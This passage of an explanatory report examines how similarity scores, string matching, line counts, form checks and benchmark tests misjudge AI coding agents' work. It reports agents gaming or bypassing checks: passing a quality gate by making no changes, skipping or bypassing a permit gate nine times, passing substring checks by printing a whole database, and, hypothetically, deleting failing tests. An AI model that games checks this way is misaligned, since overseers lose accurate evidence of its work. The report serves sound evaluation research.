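    for x in xs:
        if x < best:
            best = x
    return best

# C: another algorithm
def largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-1]
```

B returns the smallest bill, so it is right only when all the bills are equal. C sorts the bills in ascending order and takes the last one, which is always the largest.

A simple overlap score is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in both functions. A and B have 27 tokens each and share 26, which gives 52/54, or 0.96. C has 15 tokens and shares 10 with A, which gives 20/42, or 0.48. BLEU separates B and C further.

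| | B (wrong) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Token overlap with A | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | 26/27, 24/26, 22/25, 20/24 | 10/15, 5/14, 4/13, 3/12 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | e^(1 − 27/15) = 0.45 |
| BLEU | 0.90 | 0.17 |

Both scores rank the functions in the wrong order. No pass mark can fix this, because any mark low enough to accept C also accepts B.

CodeBLEU does worse on this pair. With equal weights, it raises B's score to about 0.97 because B has the same grammatical structure as A and its variables get their values from the same places. The reversed operator changes *when* "best" takes a new value, which the data-flow links don't record.

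Adding references can remove false fails like C's, but never false passes like B's. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, scores each program against every available reference solution and keeps the highest result. If C were a second reference, a program like C would score 1. B would still score at least 0.96, because taking the maximum over more references can never lower a score.

### Similarity scores against execution and human grades

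*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark, made the problem widely known. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems with tests, sampled many solutions from Codex, an early code-writing model, and computed each sample's BLEU score against the reference solution. For the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the scores of correct and incorrect samples overlapped heavily, and incorrect samples often scored higher than correct ones.

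In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) compared six metrics with programmers' grades of five models' answers to 472 short Python questions. The grades ranged from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). One question asked for code to join a list of strings. An answer that instead built a set from the wrong letters scored 48 out of 100 on BLEU.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a metric could identify the better of two models. Five models give only ten pairs, so the researchers created more by replacing between 1% and 30% of a model's answers with better or worse ones. BLEU's results differed from the programmers' judgments on 18% of pairs, and CodeBLEU's differed on 17%. ChrF, which compares sequences of characters, was the best of the six metrics and differed on 8%. In most of the cases where BLEU or CodeBLEU differed from the programmers, the metric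 showed no significant difference between the models but the programmers' judgments did. When two models' scores were less than five points apart, no metric could identify the better one with 95% confidence.

These studies used models that are now old, but the metrics remained popular. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, counted 93 publications between 2021 and 2025 that used CodeBLEU in an evaluation. They tested it alongside CrystalBLEU, which ignores n-grams that nearly all programs share; CodeBERTScore, which compares embeddings; and CodeScore, which uses a language model trained to predict the results of running the code.

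One of their experiments used 1,000 pairs of programs, each with a slow program and a faster one that does the same thing. A score that measures function should therefore not have depended on how similar the two programs looked. The rank correlation between score and surface similarity was 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore.

In another, they compared the scores of 100 equivalent pairs with those of 100 non-equivalent pairs, and repeated this with ten random samples. At first the non-equivalent pairs were solutions to different problems. Dristi and Dwyer then replaced them with pairs of a program and a slightly changed copy, keeping only copies whose output differed from the original's on every generated test input.

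| Metric | Equivalent programs | Solutions to different problems | Slightly changed, wrong copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Every metric passed the easy comparison and failed the hard one. A capable agent seldom submits a solution to a different problem, so its mistakes are probably more like those in the last column. The result also shows how much a metric's validation depends on the sample. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) had compared its metric with programmers' grades and with test results in four programming languages, and Dristi and Dwyer acknowledge that it agreed with both better than competing metrics did. Further training may partly fix the weakness. When Dristi and Dwyer added examples of this kind to CodeScore's training data, its error on new examples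 fell by up to 85%.

Dristi and Dwyer chose their pairs to expose the fault, so their numbers don't show how often it occurs in practice. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that a model made on its own. They generated 1,024 random C programs, compiled them to machine code, and had Meta's LLM Compiler translate the machine code back into a higher-level form. They then recompiled and ran the translations. Each program computes a checksum from its intermediate values as it runs, so a checksum that differs from the original program's reveals a faulty translation. They also measured how closely the recompiled code resembled the original.

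For programs compiled without optimisation, 338 translations had the correct checksum and 228 did not. The average BLEU score was 0.77 in both groups, and CodeBLEU was slightly higher for the faulty translations (0.85 against 0.84). With heavy optimisation, the correct translations averaged 0.80 on CodeBLEU and the faulty ones 0.75. The correlation between score and correctness in this case was 0.35, the strongest in the study. The experiment was a single run of one model on artificial programs, so the correlation could well be higher for ordinary software, but it would have to be much higher before a score could be used to decide whether a single translation is correct.

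Similarity scores are more informative when averaged over many tasks. *CONCUR* (2026) gave 23 models 115 problems that require concurrent Java programs, in which several threads of execution run at once. A tool called Java PathFinder explored the orders in which the threads could run and looked for faults such as deadlocks. Two of the researchers inspected 115 of the programs it had accepted and confirmed 106, so the tool's verdicts are good but imperfect. Across the 23 models, the correlation between the number of problems solved and the average CodeBLEU score works out at about 0.72. *PROBE* also found that similarity and correctness broadly aligned when it compared whole models.

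A plausible explanation is that better models write code that is both more often correct and more like what a human expert would write. Similarity scores can then help rank models without showing which programs work, but the ranking is rough. In *CONCUR*, WizardCoder solved 48 problems and Zephyr solved only 4, yet Zephyr had the higher average CodeBLEU, 0.53 compared with 0.46.

Many researchers now use similarity only as a supplement. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) counts a translation as successful only if it passes every test, and reports CodeBLEU to describe how closely the translation's structure follows the original. Tests can miss errors, but their results at least depend on what the code does.

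### String matching and short answers

Answers in words have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent has to find out what day a flight leaves, and the reference answer is "Tuesday".

| Agent's answer | Correct? | Exact match | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| It leaves on Tuesday. | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Tues. | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| Not Tuesday but Wednesday | No | Fail | Pass |
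| Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday | No | Fail | Pass |

Exact matching passes only the first answer, although the first three are all correct. Substring matching also passes the second, but a pass no longer guarantees that the answer is right, because it also passes an answer that names the reference only to deny it and an answer that lists several possibilities. Neither method recognises an equivalent phrasing unless someone has added it to the list of accepted answers.

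An agent can exploit the second weakness in multiple tasks with the same output. Zhu and colleagues found that 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks in τ-bench grade the agent's output by substring matching against reference text copied from the database. An agent that prints the whole database therefore passes all of them.

They also found that WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, overstated agents' performance by up to 5.2%. In their introduction, they attribute this to string matching, which ignored irrelevant material around the right words. In their detailed results, they give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and add another cause, a model judge that accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". String matching may therefore account for only part of the 5.2%.

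Errors in the other direction can be as large. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Kydlíček and Gandenberger that unstated assumptions about answer format understated scores by 5.3%. For example, the scoring program for the MATH dataset requires the agent's answer to begin with "Answer:", so an agent that solves the problem but introduces the result differently fails. If one benchmark contained both faults, its average score could be about right even though many individual verdicts were wrong.

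The Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires matching to handle equivalent expressions, redundant words and negation. It also requires the reference to be too complex to guess, and the task description to state any format the scoring program needs. A model judge can compare meanings instead, but it makes errors too, as WebArena shows.

### Where resemblance is what people want to know

For some questions, resemblance is the judged quantity or very close to it. If a publisher wants to know whether an agent's report contains a paragraph from a certain book word for word, a string search is enough to find out. A match is also evidence that the agent copied the text, weak if the match is a common phrase and strong if it is a long passage. Evtikhiev and colleagues left Codex out of one comparison because it had reproduced the reference solutions, including several whole classes (units of a program)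 in a single run. They concluded that Codex had seen the dataset before.

Whether edit distance is a good test for near-duplicates depends largely on why a team wants to find them. A team that wants to thin out a dataset can define a duplicate as any text within ten edits of another, so edit distance measures what the team has decided to remove. Edit distance is harder for a support team to use when merging reports of the same fault, because reports of different faults may differ only in a version number, and reports of the same fault may share hardly any words.

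Matching also works well for short answers with one standard form, such as a whole number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. It is more reliable when there are fewer correct ways to write the answer. Task writers can reduce that number by specifying a format, such as 2026-07-04 for dates, and the scoring program can ignore capitals and spaces. A match still doesn't show how the agent reached its answer, and an agent that guesses at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time on average.

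Zhu and colleagues treat a departure from a format stated in the task as a true failure, which is reasonable if another program has to read the output and accepts only that format. For someone who wants to measure mathematical skill, however, a missing label adds what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that don't reflect the skill being measured. Recording the format and the answer as separate results serves both purposes.

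### Repeated actions

Some systems compare an agent's actions with one another instead of with a reference. For example, a system might report a loop if the agent issues the same command with the same arguments five times in a row. This comparison measures exactly whether the agent repeated itself, but people usually want to know whether repeating the command can still achieve anything.

Suppose one agent checks the status of a ten-minute software build every 30 seconds, while another reruns a failing test every 30 seconds without changing anything. After five minutes, both records show ten identical commands with ten identical replies. The first agent is *polling*, a normal way to wait for a process that sends no notification, and the second is stuck. The repeated commands and replies don't show this difference. The build may finish and change the next reply, but nothing is under way that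 could change the test result, unless it varies by chance.

A deterministic program that returns to exactly the same state and receives no outside input will repeat itself forever, so a repeated state proves that it is stuck. An agent rarely meets these conditions. Its record grows with every attempt, so the model's input is never quite the same twice, and most systems choose the model's words partly at random. An agent may therefore stop retrying a command after the sixth failure even though nothing else has changed.

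The check also misses some loops, such as when an agent alternates between two useless commands and so never issues the same one twice in a row. A looser standard of similarity could catch agents that vary a failing command slightly each time, but it would also flag an agent working through 50 files with nearly the same command for each.

A count of repeated actions can therefore enforce a limit on repetition itself, for example when a service permits only 100 status requests an hour. If the count is used to judge whether the agent is stuck, a person or another program should check whether the process the agent is waiting for is still running and whether any file has changed since the last attempt. If neither is the case, the system can tell the agent that it seems to be repeating itself before taking a drastic step such as killing the run.

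## Line counts and other measures of the form of a change

Similarity scores need a reference answer, and most real work doesn't have one. Many teams therefore check features of a change that a program can measure without knowing what the code should do, such as the change's length or which files it modifies. These checks are fast and give the same result every time. Each measures a narrow property exactly, but people usually use it to judge something broader.

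| What the check observes | What people want to judge | Bad work that passes | Good work that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change adds at least 20 lines | The agent did a substantial amount of work | 20 lines of comments | A one-line fix |
| Every file named in the task has changed | The change is complete | A blank line added to each file | A fix in a file that the task did not name |
| The change includes a new test file | The new code works | A test that passes whatever the code does | A change that existing tests already cover |
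| The output ends with an agreed phrase | The agent finished | The agent prints the phrase after giving up | The agent finishes but runs out of time before printing it |
| Every box in a checklist has a tick | The agent did every step | The agent ticks the boxes without doing the steps | The agent does every step but misses a box |

### A guard that compared file names

Kawazoe's *I shipped a regex to catch AI agents* describes half a year of work on one such check. It is one engineer's account of one system, not a controlled study. It gives no error rates but explains the cause of each failure.

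The system gave agents written requests, or *tickets*. In one run, the agent saved a test file and reported success, but left out the code it was supposed to test. The project's automated checks passed. A colleague noticed the omission only by glancing at the list of changes before accepting them.

Kawazoe then wrote a guard that searched each ticket for anything that looked like a source file name and compared those names with the files the agent had changed. If a file mentioned in the ticket was missing from the changes, the guard failed the run before any slower tests began. It caught at least one real omission, when a ticket mentioned notion_sync.py but the agent had created only the test file.

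The guard relied on the implication J ⇒ M: if the agent has done the work, every file the ticket names has changed. If this had always been true, finding one of those files unchanged would have proved the work unfinished.

About half of the tickets named no files. They described a result, such as an alert after three failures in a row, and left the agent to find the relevant code. The guard had nothing to compare, so it passed all of these runs. Its false fail rate on these runs was zero and its false pass rate was 100%.

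Other tickets named files that needed no change. A ticket might ask for a feature in foo.py and mention bar.py as background. The agent would correctly leave bar.py alone, but the guard would fail the run, because it used a file's mention in the ticket as a proxy for the need to change it. Kawazoe made the guard ignore sections with titles such as "References" and "Notes", in English and Japanese, but engineers went on to write sections called "Background", "Prior Art" and "Linked Issues". Each new exclusion also left the guard less text in which to find files that did need changes.

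Sometimes the guard got M itself wrong. When it had no list of changed files from the machine running the agent, it searched the agent's printed output for file names. The system cut long output at a fixed length, and if the cut fell partway through a name, the guard treated that file as unchanged. Kawazoe asked agents to print a list of changed files at the end of each run, but an agent that ran out of time or turns never printed it.

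The failure that ended the project occurred on a ticket whose work was already done. To check whether the ticket still needed attention, an agent ran a command that installs the program's libraries. The command also rewrote the *lockfile*, which records the exact version of each library. The agent correctly concluded that there was nothing to do and printed an agreed marker to say so, but the system automatically saved the new lockfile. The guard detected a change, checked for the file named in the ticket, and failed the run because only the lockfile had changed. The judged quantity was whether the program now did what the ticket asked. The list of changes was the wrong thing to examine because a program can already do what a ticket asks without being changed.

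Kawazoe fixed this by skipping the guard whenever the marker was present. But the guard existed because Kawazoe did not trust agents to report their own success, and now it depended on such a report. Kawazoe deleted the guard in a single *commit* (a saved set of changes) that removed 742 lines and added 39, and also deleted about 280 tests of the guard.

The system kept an older step that runs verification commands written for each ticket, such as tests or a type checker. If a command fails, the agent receives the end of the output and tries again, up to twice. Kawazoe argues that these commands catch everything the guard caught and more. For example, a test written without its implementation fails when it tries to load the missing code.

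This is true only if the commands exist and test the work. In the incident that led Kawazoe to write the guard, the project's automated checks had passed even though the implementation was missing. To prevent tickets without commands, Kawazoe makes the commands a required field. A hurried engineer could still enter a command that always succeeds, and checking that the field is filled in would again check only form.

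Kawazoe kept the list that agents print of their changed files, but only to help engineers investigate surprising runs. The marker for work already done still affects the outcome of a run. Kawazoe accepts such a marker if printing it by mistake would make the system take a safer path, but not if it would make the system skip a check that could have found real faults. By this test, the marker is safe only if something else confirms that the work is done, because otherwise an agent could finish any ticket by claiming that there was nothing to do.

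### When making no change passes

Nishio reports in *Zero Changes Passed Our Quality Gate* that an agent got through a quality gate in this way. Nishio's system scores test files on 41 points and assigns an agent to improve any file that scores badly. The tests in one such file ran every line of a function but checked only that it returned something, so they would have passed even if someone had replaced the function's code with a line that returned an empty object. The agent saw that the tests covered 100% of the lines, reported that there was nothing to improve, and stopped.

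The gate then checked the changed files for style errors, type errors and failing tests. Since no files had changed, it found no errors and marked the task as complete. The statement "every changed file is free of errors" was *vacuously* true because there were no changed files. The judged quantity was whether the tests had become stronger, and they had not.

Nishio's system now rejects an agent's first attempt to finish such a task without changes, because the low score that triggered the task suggests that there is work to do. It accepts a second attempt, because the score is sometimes wrong. An agent can still pass by giving the same answer twice. Scoring the unchanged file again would probably produce another low score, so a repeated disagreement between the agent and the score would be a good reason for a person to look at the tests.

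### Correct paperwork for broken code

A program that checks a form or checklist can test only what someone recorded, which may differ from what they did. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for Zabriskie, an app where friends discuss the music they are hearing. Agents submitted their work as *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that others can review before merging them into the main code. Each pull request needed a permit, a file that stated the scope and risk of the change and pointed to a second file containing evidence.

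Agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times, and repairs to the gate caused new faults. One version of the gate updated the evidence file whenever anyone submitted work, then rejected the submission because a file had changed, so for a while nobody could submit anything.

In April 2026, the app went down even though the gate had worked as designed. An agent had added a heart animation to the live chat. The animation used *hooks*, which are functions that React, the library behind the app's pages, runs each time it draws a component. React requires a component to call the same number of hooks every time. This component called fewer while the page was loading than afterwards, so React crashed once loading finished. Because the component wrapped nearly every page, the whole app went blank.

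The permit was in order, and the gate correctly confirmed that the paperwork existed and that the tests cited in the evidence file had passed. But those tests ran while the page was still loading and found the loading symbol, so neither the paperwork nor the test results showed that the page worked.

The gate would also have delayed the repair, because undoing the change through a pull request meant passing the same gate and tests. Meiklejohn did not have ten minutes to wait and instead rolled back three releases directly on the hosting service. A compulsory check can therefore do harm by delaying good work, even work it would eventually pass. After the outage, Meiklejohn changed the tests to fail on any uncaught page error, which is much closer to measuring what users need.

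### From single changes to productivity

Managers use similar counts to judge how much a programmer or a company produces. Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, objected to measuring programmers by the number of lines they produce each month. He argued that the measure encourages "insipid code", but his main complaint was that lines should count as "lines spent", not "lines produced". A longer program gives people more to read, test and maintain, so of two programs that do the same job equally well, the shorter is usually preferable. By Kawazoe's account, deleting the guard improved the system, but a count of lines produced would record the deletion as minus 703 lines.

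Some companies instead count merged pull requests, which have at least passed the company's process for accepting work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

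By April 2026, merged pull requests per engineer had reached 2.31 times their level before the target. Some of this increase may have had other causes. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for company-wide changes in the same month, they estimated a gain of 1.46 times. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

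A target like this gives developers a reason to split one change into several. He and colleagues found no sign of that. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the increase was not concentrated in routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers concluded that developers had not simply gamed the measure, but cautioned that their checks "do not show the value of the added code". Larger pull requests are evidence against splitting, but the extra lines could come from wordier code. Bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or faults in new AI-written code.

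Meanwhile, the company changed how it reviewed pull requests.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. A merged pull request in 2026 had therefore often received less human scrutiny than one in early 2025, though both counted equally. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that this share could miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

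How large a productivity gain appears depends heavily on what researchers count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. For agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, they estimated these increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

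| Measured quantity | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines changed | 741% |
| Different files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Different projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | 20% |

By these estimates, developers changed more than eight times as many lines but published only a fifth more releases. Including the effects of autocomplete and of agents that work unattended, the researchers estimate a total increase of 180% in commits and 30% in releases. They attribute most of the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing and combining changes. They accept that wordy AI-written code may inflate line and file counts, but argue that this would not affect commits or releases.

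More software did not lead to more use of new software. Before coding agents spread, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps were released each month. By April 2026, the number had risen to about 100,000. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, as did downloads of new Android apps. Downloads of new Chrome extensions were already falling and continued to fall. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

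The new apps may be worse, or there may be too many for people to discover. Demirer and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and had barely a year of data from the coding-agent period. Downloads and ratings are also imperfect measures of value, and the study leaves out programs that companies write for their own use.

### The share of code that AI writes

AI companies often report how much of their own code AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

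Such a share doesn't show how much more the company produces. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If the engineer now writes 20 and Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% and the total has not changed. If the engineer still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, the share is again 80%, but the total is five times as large. In general, if people write as much as before and AI adds to it, a share s means that the total has grown by a factor of

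1 / (1 − s),

which is 5 for a share of 80% and 10 for 90%. If AI only replaces lines that people would have written, the factor is 1 whatever the share. Neither calculation takes account of what the lines are worth.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because line counts measure quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which weakens the incentive to pad code but doesn't make line counts a good measure of output.

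An earlier dispute shows that the share of code written by AI depends on which code one counts. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and he later said that this had come true within Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the prediction, disagreed. It estimated, partly from private conversations, that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines at the company. The share was probably closer to 90% if one also counted all other code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts.

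Redwood Research also guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, and expected at least a fourfold gain if AI wrote 90% of merged code. They disagree largely about how much the additional lines are worth, and a more accurate count of who wrote them would not resolve that.

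The share is useful for knowing how much of a program people did not write themselves. A company can use it to estimate how much of its code might contain a fault typical of one model, or how much people understand only if they have reviewed it.

### What the form of a change can settle

A check can enforce rules about form without any inference. If a team's reviewers can't read more than 400 lines at a time, a program can reject longer changes. The team has to decide whether to count lines that other programs generate, such as those in a lockfile. An agent may respond by splitting a long change into two, but this does no harm if each part makes sense alone, because the team wanted changes short enough to review. If a manager counts pull requests as output, though, the same split makes it look as if more work was done.

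An empty change proves failure only if someone has already established that the program needs a change, for example with a test that has just reproduced the fault. Otherwise, the work may already have been done, as in Kawazoe's lockfile case.

Teams can also forbid agents to edit certain files, such as those that handle payments. An automated check can get an exact list of edited files from version control, the software that records changes to a program, and reject any change to a forbidden file. This is safer than relying on the agent's output for the list. The check can't establish that payments still work as before, because the agent may have edited a function elsewhere that the payment code uses.

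The size and location of a change can also help a team decide whether a person should read it. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may go ahead without human review, and a team might require review for any that delete a lot of code. Automatically rejecting every change that removes more than 500 lines would be a mistake, since it would have blocked the deletion of Kawazoe's guard. But an agent that deletes 700 lines of failing tests so that the remaining ones pass produces a similar line count, and someone has to read the change to tell the two apart.

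## Tests, proofs and final-state checks

The size and location of a change show little about whether it works, and running the program gives better evidence. A *test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, so it measures what the program does. A *final-state check* is similar but applies to other kinds of work. For example, it might compare a database with the one a correct run should produce. A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Few automatic checks come closer than these three to the judged quantity, but their results can differ from it.

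### What a test can prove

Suppose the developer of the billing program adds a test that a customer who pays $2 a day throughout January is billed $62. The old code produces $60, so it fails the test, which proves that it is faulty. If the new code produces $62, it is right for that customer, but it may still be wrong for February in a leap year or for someone who joined on 31 January. Passing the test is therefore necessary for correctness (J ⇒ M) but not sufficient.

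Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a machine that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at 20 microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years.

Tests can show whether a program is correct when it has few enough possible inputs to try them all, though agents' work is rarely this simple. For example, a function that takes the number of a month and returns its length in a non-leap year has twelve valid inputs, so twelve tests are enough, provided that the result depends only on the input.

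To write a test, someone also has to know the expected result. A way to tell right behaviour from wrong is called an oracle, and finding one is the *test oracle problem*. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Such programs are common, because people often write a program to find an answer they don't have. One remedy she discussed is a *pseudo-oracle*, a second program written independently for the same purpose. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but both can be wrong even when they agree, for instance if both programmers assumed that every month has 30 days.

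Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed other remedies in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Testers can take the expected behaviour from a formal specification, compare the program with an earlier version, or rely on general rules such as that a program should not crash. They can also check how results relate to each other without knowing what any of them should be. If every daily charge doubles, the monthly total should double too. This check would catch some faults in a billing program but not the missing 31st, because a total that leaves out one day also doubles.

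The expected result may be wrong. If the developer had made the same 30-day mistake and calculated $60 for January, the faulty program would pass the test and the repaired one would fail. A failure is therefore conclusive only if the test is correct, and audits of popular benchmarks show that their tests are often incorrect.

### Faults in benchmark tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each based on an issue that people had already fixed in a real project. An agent receives the old code and a description of the issue, but not the tests. Some of the tests for each problem fail on the old code and pass after the human repair. Others pass both before and after, and are used to check whether the agent's repair has broken something else. Requiring some tests to fail beforehand rules out a suite like the billing program's April tests, which would have passed without any repair.

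OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
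|---|---|---|
| The tests require particular details of the code | 35.5% | Tests for the program pylint import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions |
| The tests cover work that the description leaves out | 18.8% | Tests for the library SymPy cover three issues, but the description covers only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI's summary attributes all of these to tests that reject correct solutions, while its detailed account attributes them to the tests, the description or both. Either way, an agent can meet every requirement in the description and still fail.

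The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the others are sound. It doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because faulty tests are more likely among problems that a good model keeps failing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems were invalid, depending partly on how strictly one judges them.

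Faulty tests don't always produce a false fail, since the agent's repair may also be wrong. METR asked maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, to read 31 repairs, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. METR did not choose the 31 repairs at random, so the result is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole.

The tests can also pass incorrect repairs. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which agents passed the tests without a correct repair on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

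OpenAI at first advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review, software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. In 9.4% of all the public tasks, the engineers most often blamed tests that let incomplete work pass, compared with 4.1% in the other review. The estimate may be too low because neither review covered the tasks that the filter had not flagged.

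The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. A high score therefore does not show that a benchmark's tests are sound.

Running the same tests again would not expose such faults. Caban points out that a benchmark scored by one fixed rule has no second rater, so nobody can notice a disagreement. Zhu and colleagues examined the benchmarks themselves for faults. Besides the flaws in outcome validity in seven of the ten, they found flaws in task validity in seven and shortcomings in how all ten report results. They also measured the effect of several flaws.

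| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An unchanged database counts as success on deliberately impossible tasks | An agent that returns empty responses succeeds on 38% of the tasks |
| KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | Correctness appears 31 percentage points too high |
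| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | The tasks depend on live websites, which have since changed | An agent's score appears 28 points too low |

An agent that did nothing on τ-bench scored higher than one based on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could get a full score without solving any task.

KernelBench runs each program on random inputs and compares the results with those of a reference program, which serves as the oracle. The weakness of this check is its inputs. Suppose a function should replace negative numbers with zero and leave the rest unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass, no matter how many inputs the benchmark tries.

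### Passing the tests, fixing the issue and being fit to merge

A repair that passes the tests may not be ready to use, though people often treat it as if it were. Three judged quantities are involved, and a repair can have one without the next.

| Judged quantity | What it depends on | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The change passes the tests | What the program does on the tests' inputs | Run the tests |
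| The change fixes the issue | What the program does in every case that the issue concerns | Tests, if they cover those cases, or a person who understands the issue |
| The change is fit to merge | Also whether the code is readable, documented and in keeping with the project's standards | A review by people who know the project |

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a full review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human authors' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without more work. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one didn't implement the core of the task correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish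 each of the four, about a third of the time people had needed for a whole task. The researchers were not maintainers of the projects, and they reviewed only four passing changes.

In the larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. The maintainers decided whether to accept each change and gave a main reason for each rejection. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already merged.

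The maintainers accepted 68% of the human repairs, although all of them had once been merged. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower than they did on the tests. METR puts the difference at 35 points without the adjustment. It concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the reviews.

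The maintainers rejected some of these changes for not solving the reported problem or for breaking other code. If the maintainers were right, the tests wrongly passed these changes as fixes. They rejected others for poor style or departing from the project's standards. Those changes may still fix the issue completely, in which case the tests were correct to pass them as fixes, but passing did not show that they should be merged.

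The gap varies by project and perhaps by reviewer. After the adjustment, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each. The agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers can usually respond to comments and try again. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

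Estimates of how long a task AI can complete also depend on what counts as success. METR measured the length of tasks by how long people need to do them, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes if the change only has to pass the tests, but about 8 minutes if a maintainer has to accept it. Both estimates are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

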